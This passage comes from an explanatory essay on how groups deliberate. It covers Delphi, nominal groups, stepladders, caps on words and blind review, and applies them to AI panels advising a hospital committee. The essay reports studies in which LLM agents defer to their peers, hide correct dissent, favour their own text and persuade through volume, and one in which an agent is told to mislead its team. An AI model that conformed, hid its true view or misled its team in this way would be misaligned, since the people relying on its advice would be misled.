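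The same habit of compromising protected teams from sabotage. When the researchers gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to mislead the others, the team's performance barely fell. Averaging opinions makes it harder for a lone member to sway the panel, even when that member has the right answer. Pappu and colleagues suspect that models compromise because they are trained to be agreeable, but they haven't tested this.

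### When discussion beats a vote

Pappu and colleagues also gave 100 questions from each of five standard tests to teams of more capable models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These teams didn't know which member was best at each question.

| Test | Vote without discussion | Discussion, then vote | Best single model | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 83% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
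| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 73% | 76% | 78% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 44% | 51% | 52% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 14% | 28% | 29% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 61% | 63% | 73.5% | 79% |

The researchers' main finding is that teams fell 6% to 41% short of the standard in the last column, which they could reach only by always knowing which member was right. The teams nearly matched the best single model on four of the five tests. Discussion also did better than a plain vote on every test, although with 100 questions the smaller differences could be due to chance.

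Other studies are less favourable to discussion. Pappu and colleagues report that in *Debate or Vote* (2025), voting rather than debate produced nearly all the gains from having several models. According to *Minority Sentinel* (2026), *Debate or Vote* also found no significant difference between debating and answering independently when answers were combined the same way. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), models that started in a correct majority ended up right more than 97% of the time, but debates seldom overturned a wrong majority.

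The difference may come from which models are on the panel. Pappu's teams deliberately mixed strong and weak models. Three weak models can outvote a strong one, but discussion lets the strong one explain its answer. Discussion is likely to add less when the panel consists of copies of the same model.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, offer a more general explanation. In their mathematical model, an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway with probability *c*. If it does so, it also adopts that answer privately with probability *a*. Agents that state their own view may reconsider when they see others disagree, and γ is the net rate at which this turns wrong answers into right ones. If nearly everyone starts out wrong, each round multiplies the share of agents who privately hold the right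 answer by

Λ = 1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)γ.

The correct minority grows when Λ is above 1, which happens when *c* is below γ/(γ + *a*). With illustrative values of *a* = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, this threshold is about 55%. The correct minority then grows by 27% per round if agents hide their disagreement 30% of the time, and shrinks by 28% per round if they hide it 80% of the time.

The researchers compared this with panels built from nine models, mostly on tasks that divided the relevant facts among the members. Each round, every agent posted a recommendation and could share one private fact. On three of the four sets of tasks, panels gained less from discussion the further they were above their threshold. The pattern on the fourth was unclear. Telling agents that a lone correct dissent was worth more than agreement made them hide their views less often. When the researchers replaced every public answer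 with the majority's, nearly all the gain disappeared, which is good evidence that hidden dissent causes the problem. Publishing agents' private answers helped only GPT-4o mini, because the other three models in that experiment were already giving their private answers in public.

Panels gained more from discussion when the researchers switched reasoning off or, for one model, turned it down. Reasoning models hid their disagreement less often than GPT-4o mini, but they were quicker to privately adopt the majority's answer. They also mostly shared facts that supported their own choice. GPT-4o mini was worse at using the facts but shared more of the decisive ones. The mathematical model underestimated how often panels recovered from a wrong start because it does not represent facts, and panels recovered when a member shared a fact that the others lacked.

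These agents exchanged votes and facts but no arguments, so a panel can settle on a wrong answer without any rhetoric. A persuasive argument may only have to convince three of the five members at the start, since the other two will often follow. If all five run on the same model, they are also persuaded by the same kind of writing, and a single well-written memo could convince them all. The hospital manager would then see a unanimous recommendation that is hardly better evidence than one model's opinion.

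## Independent judgments first, and limits on how much each side may say

A manager who consults five AI agents could learn more by collecting each agent's answer before that agent reads the others'. Committees can do the same by taking private votes before discussion. A group can also cap how much each side may say. These rules change only the order and amount of discussion. They take little effort to apply, and neither requires anyone to judge which arguments are good.

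### Errors that average out

Suppose nine committee members each estimate how many minutes a plan would cut from the average wait. Their estimates are right on average, but each is typically off by 12 minutes (the standard deviation of the errors), and the errors are unrelated. Some members guess too high and others too low, so much of the error cancels when the committee averages the estimates. The average of *n* independent estimates has a typical error of 12/√*n* minutes, which is 4 minutes for nine people.

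Now suppose one member, no better informed than the rest, speaks first. Each of the others moves a fraction *w* of the way towards that member's estimate before writing anything down. The speaker's error now enters the average once in full and eight more times in part, and it can't cancel against itself. The average's typical error becomes

12 × √{[(1 + (*n* − 1)*w*)/*n*]² + (*n* − 1)[(1 − *w*)/*n*]²}.

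| How far the others move towards the speaker | Typical error, nine members | Typical error, 100 members |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 4.0 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| A quarter of the way | 4.9 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| Halfway | 6.9 minutes | 6.1 minutes |
| All the way | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |

If everyone else moves halfway toward one member's estimate, a group of nine is only as accurate as three independent members, and a group of 100 is less accurate than four. The result also looks more trustworthy than it is, because the others now differ from one another half as much as before. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes the same pattern in real crowds. Once people learn what others have guessed, their estimates bunch together, and the group can seem to agree on a value far from the truth.

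Following a speaker who knows more, however, can make the average more accurate. If the speaker's typical error were 3 minutes instead of 12, moving halfway toward the speaker's estimate would reduce the average's error from 3.8 minutes to 2.5. This may partly explain why experiments on social influence disagree. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022) cites some in which it improved estimates and others in which it led to herding. Private first votes only put the other eight opinions on record, so the committee can still follow its expert later.

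Voting privately can't remove an error that members already share. If everyone in a group of nine asked the same chatbot about waiting times the evening before, even their private votes aren't independent.

### The Delphi method

The best-known procedure built on private estimates is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) wrote in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* that the method's purpose was to obtain the most reliable consensus of a group of experts. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) identified three problems with ordinary discussion. First, the person who talks most has a strong influence on the group, although how much people talk has very little to do with how much they know. Second, much of the talk serves the interests of individuals or the group instead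 of solving the problem. Third, members feel pressure to conform, as they did in Asch's experiments.

A typical Delphi exercise works like this.

1. Each expert privately answers a questionnaire, usually with a number, such as the year by which a technology will exist.
2. An organiser sends everyone an anonymous summary, often the median answer and the range that contains the middle half of the answers.
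3. The experts answer again. In the version that Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, described, the organiser invites anyone outside the middle range to defend their answer or reconsider it.
4. After a few rounds, the organiser takes the median or mean of the final answers as the group's judgment, even if the experts still disagree.

RAND tested the method in 1968, mainly on students from the University of California, Los Angeles, with questions such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. In one experiment, two groups of five each answered 20 questions, half by discussion and half by questionnaire. The questionnaires gave the more accurate answer on 13 questions and discussion on seven, a difference that could be due to chance. In the wider series, the median answer changed between the first and second rounds on 140 of 220 questions, and 64% of those changes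 were improvements, most of them small.

Dalkey's explanation was that people who kept their first answer tended to have been more accurate than people who changed it. Those who changed mostly moved towards the group's median, which brought the group's average closer to the answers of those who hadn't changed. But answers moved towards the median much more strongly than towards the truth, so they converged faster than they improved. Even anonymous feedback can therefore make a group look surer than it should be.

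Later studies mostly favour Delphi. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, counted five studies in which it beat ordinary discussion groups, one in which it lost and two ties. Compared with the average answer of people who never interacted, it did better in 12 studies and worse in two, again with two ties. This second result is weaker than it looks, because seven of the 12 wins were not statistically significant or held only under certain conditions, and two of the other five may report the same data. In some experiments, control groups that answered the same questions again without any feedback did as well as the Delphi groups or better. Much of Delphi's advantage over a meeting may therefore come from its simplest steps, which are collecting answers privately, asking the questions again and averaging the results.

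The evidence conflicts on whether the organiser should circulate people's reasons as well as their numbers. Dalkey found that doing so didn't help. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright found that people who received reasons changed their forecasts less readily than people who received averages, but were more likely to change them in the right direction. The questions may explain the difference, since a student guessing the number of telephones in Africa has few reasons worth sharing. Reasons matter a great deal for a hospital plan, but circulating them also lets the best writer regain influence over the group.

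Harold Sackman's *Delphi Critique* (1975) attacked the Delphi method as manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus. The charge is harsh, but the organiser does choose the questions and write the summaries. An AI that condenses 20 experts' reasons into a page has the same power as an AI facilitator that decides which points to repeat. The organiser can avoid this by circulating the reasons word for word, but this brings back each expert's writing style.

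### Nominal groups and stepladders

Committees that want to meet in person can use the nominal group technique, which André Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven developed to identify an organisation's problems and devise programmes to solve them. *How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques* (McMillan, King and Tully, 2016) describes four stages. Members write down ideas in silence, take turns reading them out, discuss them to clarify what each one means, and then vote on or rank them. According to *The ideal healthcare*, a study that used the technique with chronically ill patients and their carers, the technique's main advantage over an ordinary focus group is that one or two outspoken people can't drive the discussion.

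The technique doesn't seem to be more accurate than Delphi overall. Rowe and Wright found two studies in which nominal groups did better, one of them by the technique's inventors, three with no notable difference, and one in which Delphi did better. They suspect that discussing the ideas may give too much weight to the most vocal or eloquent members, which the silence was meant to prevent. Burton (1987), in *The Acute Susceptibility of Nominal Grouping to Negativity*, also reported that even slight negativity could significantly change the vote.

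In the stepladder technique, two people start the discussion and the others join one at a time. Each newcomer has already thought about the problem alone and presents a solution before hearing the group's ideas. They then discuss the problem together, and the group may not decide until everyone has joined. Rogelberg and O'Connor (1998) explain the reasoning in *Extending the Stepladder Technique*. Quiet members have to speak, and newcomers can't conform to a view they haven't heard, so the group should find it easier to notice who knows most.

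They had 52 groups of four students rank 12 items by usefulness after a plane crash in winter, and compared the rankings with those of wilderness experts. On a scale from 28 (worst) to 100 (best), stepladder groups averaged 59 and ordinary groups 54. Stepladder groups outdid their own best member 62% of the time, compared with 23% for ordinary groups. But stepladder groups took about 26 minutes, compared with 12 for ordinary groups. Neither had a time limit, so the extra time may be part of how the technique works, but ordinary groups might have done as well if they had talked for longer.

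Other researchers have had less success with the stepladder technique. Foster and Coovert (1997), in *The Influences of Communication Media and Decision-Making Technique on Team Decision Outcomes*, tested 80 teams on a similar task set in the desert. The technique gave teams a small but not statistically significant advantage in person, and none when they communicated by computer. Winquist and Franz (2008) reported a series of failed replications in *Does the Stepladder Technique improve group decision making?* A committee that meets by text chat, where AI participants are easiest to add, has little reason to adopt the technique.

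### Measuring who moved the group

A record of first votes lets a committee see how far discussion moved its members' views, and towards whose, whatever procedure follows. For example, five members could privately score a plan from 0 to 100 before and after they discuss it.

| Member | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 80 | 80 |
| Manager | 55 | 70 |
| Finance director | 45 | 65 |
| Porter | 40 | 60 |
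| Nurse | 30 | 55 |
| Average | 50 | 66 |

The group's average rose by 16 points, although the surgeon's score didn't change. The other four's average rose from 42.5 to 62.5, which closed 53% of the initial 37.5-point gap between them and the surgeon.

Rogelberg and O'Connor used a simpler measure for their survival rankings. For each member, they added up the differences between the member's initial ranking of each item and the group's final ranking, with a smaller total indicating more influence. By this measure, the best-informed members of stepladder groups had the most influence on average. But a member who held a typical opinion from the start will score as influential even without speaking. Measuring how far the others moved towards each person partly avoids this problem.

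Neither number shows that the movement was a mistake, because the surgeon may have told the others something decisive. A committee can learn more by keeping records over many meetings and checking whether it moves just as far towards the surgeon when the surgeon turns out to be wrong. An AI assistant has no vote to move towards, but the committee can note which plan the assistant's briefing favoured and compare the shifts with those in meetings held without the assistant. One meeting isn't enough to separate the assistant's influence from that of everything else people said.

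First votes are a poor substitute for discussion when members know different things. In the hidden-profile experiments, most members preferred the wrong candidate at the start, so counting those votes would have confirmed the error. Discussion can help with simpler estimates too. In *Adolescents show collective intelligence which can be driven by a geometric mean*, 96 of 147 participants did better with their group's agreed estimate than with their own first one. Most of the benefit was gone when they answered alone again, as only 76 beat their first estimate, about what chance would produce.

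### Reflection before the discussion

Members can also prepare for a discussion by answering an AI's questions. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind and MIT, tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Participants read a neutral introduction to a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, and rated their support for it. For the next seven minutes, some talked to a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Each group then discussed the policy by text.

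The researchers had instructed the chatbot to stay neutral and keep its replies to two or three sentences, so the study didn't test a chatbot that argues at length for one side. Discussions after a chatbot conversation scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on an index of quality than discussions after the video, and 0.27 higher than those after solitary writing. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. The gain came from groups whose members disagreed at the start, and the chatbot made no detectable difference in groups whose members were all on the same side.

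Solitary writing didn't improve the discussions, and it left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did. Procedures that begin with private judgments may therefore be safer if they ask members only for a score, because writing a defence of it can harden their views before anyone else has spoken.

The index measures how people talk, including how fully they justify their views, how respectfully they treat counterarguments and whether they look for common ground. The groups didn't have to decide anything, and the policies have no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether reflection leads to better decisions. It also doesn't show that fluent members had less influence afterwards. The same AI model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, acted as the chatbot and scored the discussions, so participants may have picked up habits from it that raise its scores. This concern is smaller because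 the scores agreed well with those of a second Google model and with human checks on 108 messages.

Participants' opinions moved about equally far overall in all three conditions, which suggests that the chatbot didn't steer them much. But it did affect when they changed their minds. Before the discussion began, 30% of those who talked to the chatbot had already changed their rating, compared with 17% of those who watched the video. A committee that uses such a tool should therefore record first votes before the session with the AI. Otherwise, any effect the AI had on members' opinions will be mistaken for part of their original views.

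### Caps on words, claims and time

A cap gives each side the same maximum number of words, claims or minutes, so that nobody can win by saying more. Hackenburg and colleagues provide the best evidence that this might work. When they limited an AI to arguing at human length and speed, its 4.1-point lead over coached debaters disappeared.

The limits behind that result applied to each message, not to the whole conversation, and the capped AI sent more messages than the debaters did (6.4 per conversation compared with 4.7). Multiplying average message length by average number of messages gives roughly 350 words per conversation for the capped AI, 280 for the debaters and 1,900 for the uncapped AI. Cutting the AI's output by more than 80% therefore reduced its persuasive effect by only about 30%. A committee that trims an AI's briefing from ten pages to seven will probably notice no difference.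 A cap also needs to cover the total, since a side limited to short messages can send more of them.

Equal limits put the AI level with the debaters, but they don't make listeners better at judging substance. The researchers also changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't show which limit mattered more. A speed limit has no effect when members read the AI's paper beforehand.

Group behaviour is harder to infer from the experiment, because its listeners had no colleagues and heard no rival advocate. In a committee, three members who favour one plan can each use their full allowance and together outtalk the only supporter of another. To prevent this, the cap has to apply to sides instead of speakers, and someone has to decide which side each member is on, including members who only ask questions.

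The effect of a limit also depends on whether it applies to words, speaking time or claims. Word limits are easy to enforce, but they favour dense writing. Limits on speaking time suit meetings, though they favour people who talk fast. Limiting the number of claims is the most direct way to control claim density, but someone has to count the claims, which can be difficult when a skilled writer puts several in one sentence.

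Every cap removes true and useful information along with the padding, and listeners felt they had learned less from the capped AI. The most serious loss is information that only one member has. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three choose between two professors for a teaching award, and found that the quality of the decision depended only on how much of this unshared information the group discussed.

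Tight limits are likely to reduce mentions of unshared information most. In the arithmetic from the hidden-profile research, each of four members had a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they knew. If a cap halves that to 15%, the chance that a fact known to all four comes up falls by about a third, from 76% to 48%. The chance for a fact known to only one member falls by half, from 30% to 15%. A committee could reduce this effect by giving everyone a short turn, outside the cap, to report anything the papers leave out. Corrections should be exempt too, because refuting a one-sentence false claim may take a paragraph.

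A cap also doesn't limit how a persuader chooses what to say. Suppose an AI can draft 40 arguments for its side and a human advocate can think of five, all drawn from the same bell curve of persuasiveness, and each may present three. The AI's three most persuasive arguments will average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the human's about 0.6. This selection would help the committee if the most persuasive arguments were also the soundest, but accuracy made little difference to how persuasive claims were in Hackenburg's experiments, so the AI's three may be more persuasive without being sounder.

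## Blind review: hiding who made the argument

Suppose the hospital committee lets the surgeon and the porter each submit three arguments of the same length. The other members still know whose arguments they are reading unless the committee also uses blind review. Academic conferences call a review double-blind, and astronomers call it dual-anonymous, if authors and reviewers don't know one another's names. In a single-blind review, the reviewers know who the authors are, but the authors don't know who the reviewers are.

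When an argument has no name on it, members can't defer to the surgeon's rank, rely on his reputation or support him out of loyalty. They also can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote it, which may make them more critical of an AI's argument, as Tomaino's experiments suggest. But hiding the source won't remove the AI's advantage, because the listeners in Hackenburg's experiments also didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

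Blind review hides the author's name but leaves the argument's eloquence, length and confidence visible. In the toy model with five authors, suppose the surgeon's name and his prose each make his plan look half a standard deviation better than it is. He wins 49% of the time when the judge can see his name and 33% when the judge can't, compared with 20% for an author with no advantage.

### The same papers with and without names

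The best tests of blind review give the same submission to reviewers who see the authors' names and to reviewers who don't.

*Blinded versus Unblinded Review* (Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test with 530 submissions to the annual conference of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making. According to *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* (2025), a summary by the journal's publisher, INFORMS, the researchers randomly assigned more than 100 reviewers to either blinded or unblinded review. Each submission received at least three reviews of each kind.

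Reviewers who saw names favoured submissions with senior co-authors and gave Asian first authors lower ratings than white ones. Male first authors also received slightly higher ratings from these reviewers, but their advantage was larger when names were hidden.

The two systems agreed on only 40% of the top-rated submissions. Much of that disagreement could arise even if names had no effect, because two panels that follow identical rules also disagree a lot. If their average scores correlate at 0.5 and each panel picks its top fifth, they will agree on about 44% of their picks. Pleskac says in UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* (2025) that the differences between individual reviewers were by far the biggest effect the team measured. The researchers still recommend hiding names, and suggest using a lottery to choose among the top submissions.

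Showing reviewers the names didn't make their ratings more accurate. The two systems' ratings predicted eventual publication about equally well, and neither predicted the quality of the accepted talks.

Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, ran a similar experiment at Cosyne, a conference on computational neuroscience, and tracked the papers for five years. Each of 657 submissions had two reviewers who saw the authors' names and two who didn't. With names visible, papers by established researchers scored nearly 0.25 standard deviations higher than papers by students. Hiding the names shrank that gap by more than 60%, and the gap between the top 20 institutions and the rest by about 30%. It had no significant effect on the gender gap.

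The papers that blind reviewers would have chosen later received about as many citations as those that reviewers who saw the names would have chosen. Uchida could rule out an average difference of more than five citations, or about 0.1 standard deviations. Reviewers read only a two-page summary of each paper, so they were missing a lot of information that the names could have helped them fill in. The similar citation counts are therefore fairly strong evidence that the names weren't a useful guide to quality.

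At the first conference, seeing names helped first authors who were PhD students, but at Cosyne it hurt students. This difference may arise partly because reviewers use names to judge more than a paper's quality. In a second experiment at Cosyne, Uchida asked reviewers to predict how each submission would turn out. Most of the disadvantage to students came from reviewers' expectations about things other than quality, especially who would give a good talk, and some came from mistaken beliefs about the papers. Neither explained the advantage of prestigious institutions, which may have been simple favouritism.

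In an earlier experiment at a conference on web search, *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) similarly found that reviewers who saw authors' names favoured famous authors and prestigious institutions. Uchida objects that reviewers had some choice over which papers they reviewed, so those who saw names may have differed in other ways from those who did not.

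### Broad words at the Gates Foundation

Reviewers who can't see an author's name may still respond to how the author writes. Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray (2019), in *Is Blinded Review Enough?*, studied 6,794 proposals that American researchers sent to a Gates Foundation programme for new ideas in global health between 2008 and 2017. Reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals and didn't confer. In each round, a reviewer read more than 100 proposals on average and could give one a gold rating and up to five others a silver. The foundation awarded $100,000 to about 9% of the proposals in the sample.

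Women's proposals were about 15% less likely than men's to get a silver rating from a reviewer and about 20% less likely to get a gold. Differences in topic and publication record explained little of this gap, but differences in wording explained more than half. The researchers called a word broad if it appeared at similar rates in every topic area, as "control" and "detection" did, and narrow if it was concentrated in a few, as "brain" and "contraceptive" were. Women used narrow words more often and broad words less often, and both tendencies were associated with lower scores. To avoid circular reasoning, the researchers used only men's proposals to work out which words were associated with high scores.

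Among funded applicants, those who had used more of the broad words that reviewers liked tended to do worse on several later measures of their research. Applicants who had written more complex prose later published more and won more grants, but reviewers hadn't given them higher scores for it. Kolev and colleagues suspect that reviewers were too willing to believe broad claims.

The study was not a fixed-substance test, because nobody rewrote a narrow proposal in broad words to see whether its score rose, and broadly worded proposals may describe a different kind of idea. The foundation also had no comparison group of reviewers who saw names, so the gap might have been larger without blinding. But the study gives good reason to think that a hospital committee reading five unsigned plans could still favor one because it promises to transform patient care.

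### Telescope time

Observatories have adopted blind review on a large scale, although their evidence comes mostly from comparing years before and after the change. Men who applied for time on the Hubble Space Telescope used to succeed 23% of the time and women 19%, according to *(Un)conscious Bias in the Astronomical Profession* (2020). In 2018 the institute that runs Hubble's science programme introduced dual-anonymous review. Women then had a higher success rate than men for the first time in 18 years, at 8.7% compared with 8.0%.

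A difference that small could easily be due to chance, even with a thousand proposals. *ESA Science Programme Missions* (2024) reports that men again had the higher success rate in each of the next three rounds, but *Picture an Astronomer* (2025) cites an analysis in which the change effectively removed the gender gap. Both accounts could be right if the gap became small enough for its direction to depend mainly on luck.

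Newcomers may have gained more. *ESA Science Programme Missions* reports that early-career researchers' success rate rose from about 5% to about 30%. The second figure is far above the overall success rate in the first anonymous round, so both figures may actually be early-career researchers' share of the winning proposals. The same analysis found that XMM-Newton, a European X-ray telescope, had gender outcomes comparable to Hubble's without hiding names, and found no strong case for changing XMM-Newton's procedure.

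Elsewhere, hiding names didn't end every disparity. In a guide to writing astronomy proposals, Knapen, Boffin and colleagues (2025) cite an analysis showing that the gender gap at the European Southern Observatory survived dual-anonymous review. *Update on the Systematics in the ALMA Proposal Review Process* (2022) reports that the ALMA radio telescope in Chile adopted the procedure in 2021. Proposals from East Asia and Chile still ranked lower than those from Europe and North America. Knapen and colleagues think the cause may be that European and North American astronomers write more enthusiastically.

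They also pass on advice that women should use positive words freely in anonymous proposals but sparingly in signed ones, because people dislike women who brag. If that is right, reviewers reward the same confident sentence more under some names than others. Hiding the name would remove this double standard, but reviewers would still reward confidence in general.

### Unsigned comments in electronic meetings

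Groups can also hide names during the discussion itself. In the 1980s, researchers began building meeting rooms where people typed comments into networked computers and everyone could read them without knowing who wrote them. Terry Connolly, Leonard Jessup and Joseph Valacich used such a system in 1990 to test how anonymity affects groups looking for solutions to a problem. In each group, they planted a member who either criticised or praised the others' ideas.

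Anonymous groups with a critic produced the most comments and the most original solutions, though the average solution was no better. Groups whose members knew one another's names and heard praise were the most satisfied and thought they had been the most effective, but they produced the fewest solutions. A committee that chose a procedure by how satisfied or effective its members felt would therefore probably choose one that yields fewer solutions.

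In a 1991 experiment by Vitaly Dubrovsky, Sara Kiesler and Beheruz Sethna, groups of one high-status member and three low-status members made decisions both in person and by email. In person, the high-status member dominated and was more often the first to argue for an option, which gave that option an advantage. By email, the low-status members were about as likely to go first, and influence was more equal. Email makes status less obvious, but it also removes interruptions and the speaker's physical presence, so the experiment can't show what hiding names alone would do.

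Unsigned comments also make it easier to win an argument by posting more often. If the surgeon posts eight anonymous comments in favour of his plan, his colleagues may think that eight people support it, and an AI participant could post eighty. If each participant had a fixed label, such as "Member 3", readers could tell that the comments have one author without learning who it is.

### Models that defer to their peers

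The label that most influences an AI model may be the one that marks which answer is its own. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, tested panels of five copies of the same model. Each copy answered a question, read one other copy's answer, and answered again. The standard instructions labelled one answer as the model's own most recent opinion and the other as another agent's. The researchers defined two measures for cases in which the two answers differed.

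- **Conformity** is the probability that the agent switches to its peer's previous answer.
- **Obstinacy** is the probability that the agent repeats its own previous answer.

They don't always add up to 1, because an agent can also give a third answer. If conformity is higher, the agent may be deferring to its peer, or it may have doubted its own answer from the start. Choi and colleagues built a mathematical model to separate these explanations. In the model, an agent gives each possible answer a weight, and the probability that it chooses an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. Seeing an answer adds to that answer's weight, by an amount that depends on who gave it.

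Let *a*ₒ and *a*ₚ be the initial weights on the agent's own answer and its peer's, *w*ₒ and *w*ₚ the amounts added, and *T* the total weight afterwards. Then

conformity − obstinacy = (*a*ₚ − *a*ₒ)/*T* + (*w*ₚ − *w*ₒ)/*T*.

The first term is the difference in belief, and the second is the bias due to identity. Suppose an agent starts with a weight of 6 on its own answer, 3 on its peer's and 1 on everything else. It then adds 1 for its own answer and 5 for its peer's, for a total of 16. It now switches with probability 8/16 (50%) and stays with probability 7/16 (44%), although it initially gave its own answer twice as much weight as its peer's. If it adds 3 for each answer instead, it switches 38% of the time and stays 56% of the time.

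To make the added weights equal, the researchers removed the labels and presented the two answers in random order. They call this method "response anonymisation". The table gives the results for medical exam questions.

| Model | Conformity, with labels | Obstinacy, with labels | Gap, with labels | Gap, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.800 | 0.192 | 0.608 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.709 | 0.274 | 0.435 | 0.027 |
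| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.618 | 0.382 | 0.236 | 0.036 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.543 | 0.392 | 0.151 | −0.157 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.404 | 0.486 | −0.082 | −0.067 |

Labels made agents defer more to their peers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and test. For Qwen2.5 32B on medical questions, the labels accounted for 0.584 of the 0.608 gap.

The fall to nearly zero is not very impressive, because the gap should average zero however badly the model reasons. When two copies of a model disagree and nothing marks which answer is whose, neither copy can favour its own answer or its peer's. The result does show that the original presentation caused the deference. The order of the answers may have been part of the cause, because the standard instructions always put the agent's own answer first.

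Hiding the labels made agents better at keeping correct answers. On the medical questions, Qwen2.5 32B switched from a right answer to its peer's wrong one 64% less often, while it corrected a wrong answer only 15% less often. Yet the panels' majority-vote answers were about as accurate as before. Choi and colleagues argue that this is to be expected, because removing names gives the panel no new evidence about which answer is right.

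### Hiding an expert among the models

Anonymity could make a panel worse if one agent knows more than the others. To check this, the researchers gave copies of Qwen2.5 7B different roles, including a doctor and a general assistant, and compared how often other agents switched to each one's answers on medical questions.

| Role of the peer | Agents switched, with labels | Agents switched, without labels |
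|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 52% | 35% |
| Assistant | 64% | 43% |

Both rates fell by a third, so anonymity didn't reduce the doctor's influence more than the assistant's. The doctor had no special influence even with labels, when agents followed the assistant more often. There was little reason to prefer the doctor, since telling a model that it is a doctor doesn't add to its medical knowledge, and the two roles were each right about 80% of the time. It also isn't clear that the other agents were told which one was the doctor, because the standard instructions in the paper describe a peer only as another agent.

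The experiment therefore can't show what a panel loses by hiding a real expert, and the researchers leave larger differences in expertise for future work. But naming the expert may not help much. Pappu's teams performed far worse than their best-informed member even when every model knew who that was.

### Karpathy's llm-council

In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published llm-council, a small program that uses anonymous review. Several models from different companies answer a user's question separately. Each model then ranks the answers, which carry labels such as "Response A" so that it can't favour a particular company. Finally, a chairman model reads the answers and rankings and writes a single reply.

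Karpathy reported that models were often willing to rank a rival's answer above their own. When he used the program to discuss books, they consistently ranked GPT-5.1 first and Claude last. He wasn't sure he agreed, since he found GPT-5.1 too wordy and Claude too terse. This is one user's impression, but we would expect such a ranking if the models couldn't see names and favored longer answers. In the original code, the chairman does see the names when it writes the final answer for the user.

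### Can readers guess who wrote it?

Claire Le Goues and colleagues tested a common objection to blind review, that readers can recognise authors anyway from their topic, favourite references or a draft online. They asked reviewers at three software conferences to guess who had written the papers. In results published in 2018, between 74% and 90% of reviews contained no correct guess. Reviewers who considered themselves experts on a paper's topic guessed more often but were no more likely to be right.

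Imperfect anonymity still helps. In the toy model, an author whose name is worth one standard deviation wins 49% of the time if the judge always knows who the author is, but only about 30% of the time if the judge recognises the author in one case out of three. The real benefit may be smaller because the famous authors, whose names help them most, are also the easiest to recognise. Blind review is also harder in a small group than at a conference because members can guess who made an argument from what they already know about each other. For example, everyone on the hospital committee knows that the surgeon wants a new operating theatre.

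AI models may recognise who wrote a text when people can't. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that some models could identify their own text more often than chance, and that those that did it better favoured their own text more. Removing the stylistic traces of authorship would require rewriting the text.

### When the name is evidence

Another objection is that an author's identity can be a good reason to believe a claim. If the committee must decide whether a ward's wiring can support new scanners, it should give more weight to the electrical engineer than to the finance director. The conference experiments found little benefit from knowing who the authors were, but their reviewers were experts who could judge the work. A committee with nobody who understands wiring has to rely on credentials.

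Knowing who made an argument also helps reviewers see what that person stands to gain. If a software vendor submits one of the plans, hiding its name removes any advantage from its reputation, but also the best clue that somebody should look for a lock-in clause. Blind review could therefore leave the committee worse off if the vendor's advantage comes mostly from its prose, which reviewers still see.

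A committee can avoid much of this loss by revealing identities late. NASA asks applicants to its dual-anonymous grant programmes for a separate statement of their expertise, which panels read only after they have judged the anonymous proposal. The hospital committee could do the same and record its scores before and after members learn the names. The difference would show how much the names affected the scores, and members would have to explain any large change. Conflicts of interest can go on the anonymous form itself, as long as the description doesn't identify the author.

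### Who answers for an anonymous argument?

People who sign their arguments risk their reputation if their claims turn out to be false. This matters more when AI can supply dozens of claims that listeners have no time to check. Maruccia (2026) reported for TechSpot that arXiv, the online archive where many scientists post papers before peer review, holds everyone who signs a paper fully responsible for its content, however it was produced. Authors who leave clear evidence of unchecked AI output face a one-year ban.

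Authors can be accountable without reviewers knowing their names, because an administrator can keep a list and publish it after the decision. But the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading theoretical computer science conference, has abandoned anonymity. STOC's *General Information* for the previous edition required authors to leave their names off their submissions. Its *Call for Papers* for 2027 requires names, accepts only humans as authors and limits each person to five submissions. Authors must also post every paper publicly before the deadline.

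STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the changes to AI tools, which it says have made it much easier to produce papers that solve important open problems but that their authors don't understand. The organisers expected between 1,200 and 1,600 submissions, compared with about 800 in each of the previous two years. They give three reasons for naming authors: people should stand behind their work, names make it easier to find reviewers without conflicts of interest, and the other new rules would be hard to combine with anonymity.

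One of those rules requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the paper. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allows authors to use AI to prepare the slides, but requires at least one of them to appear on screen and give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch it, and production quality doesn't count. The video tests whether a human author understands the result, which a polished paper can no longer show.

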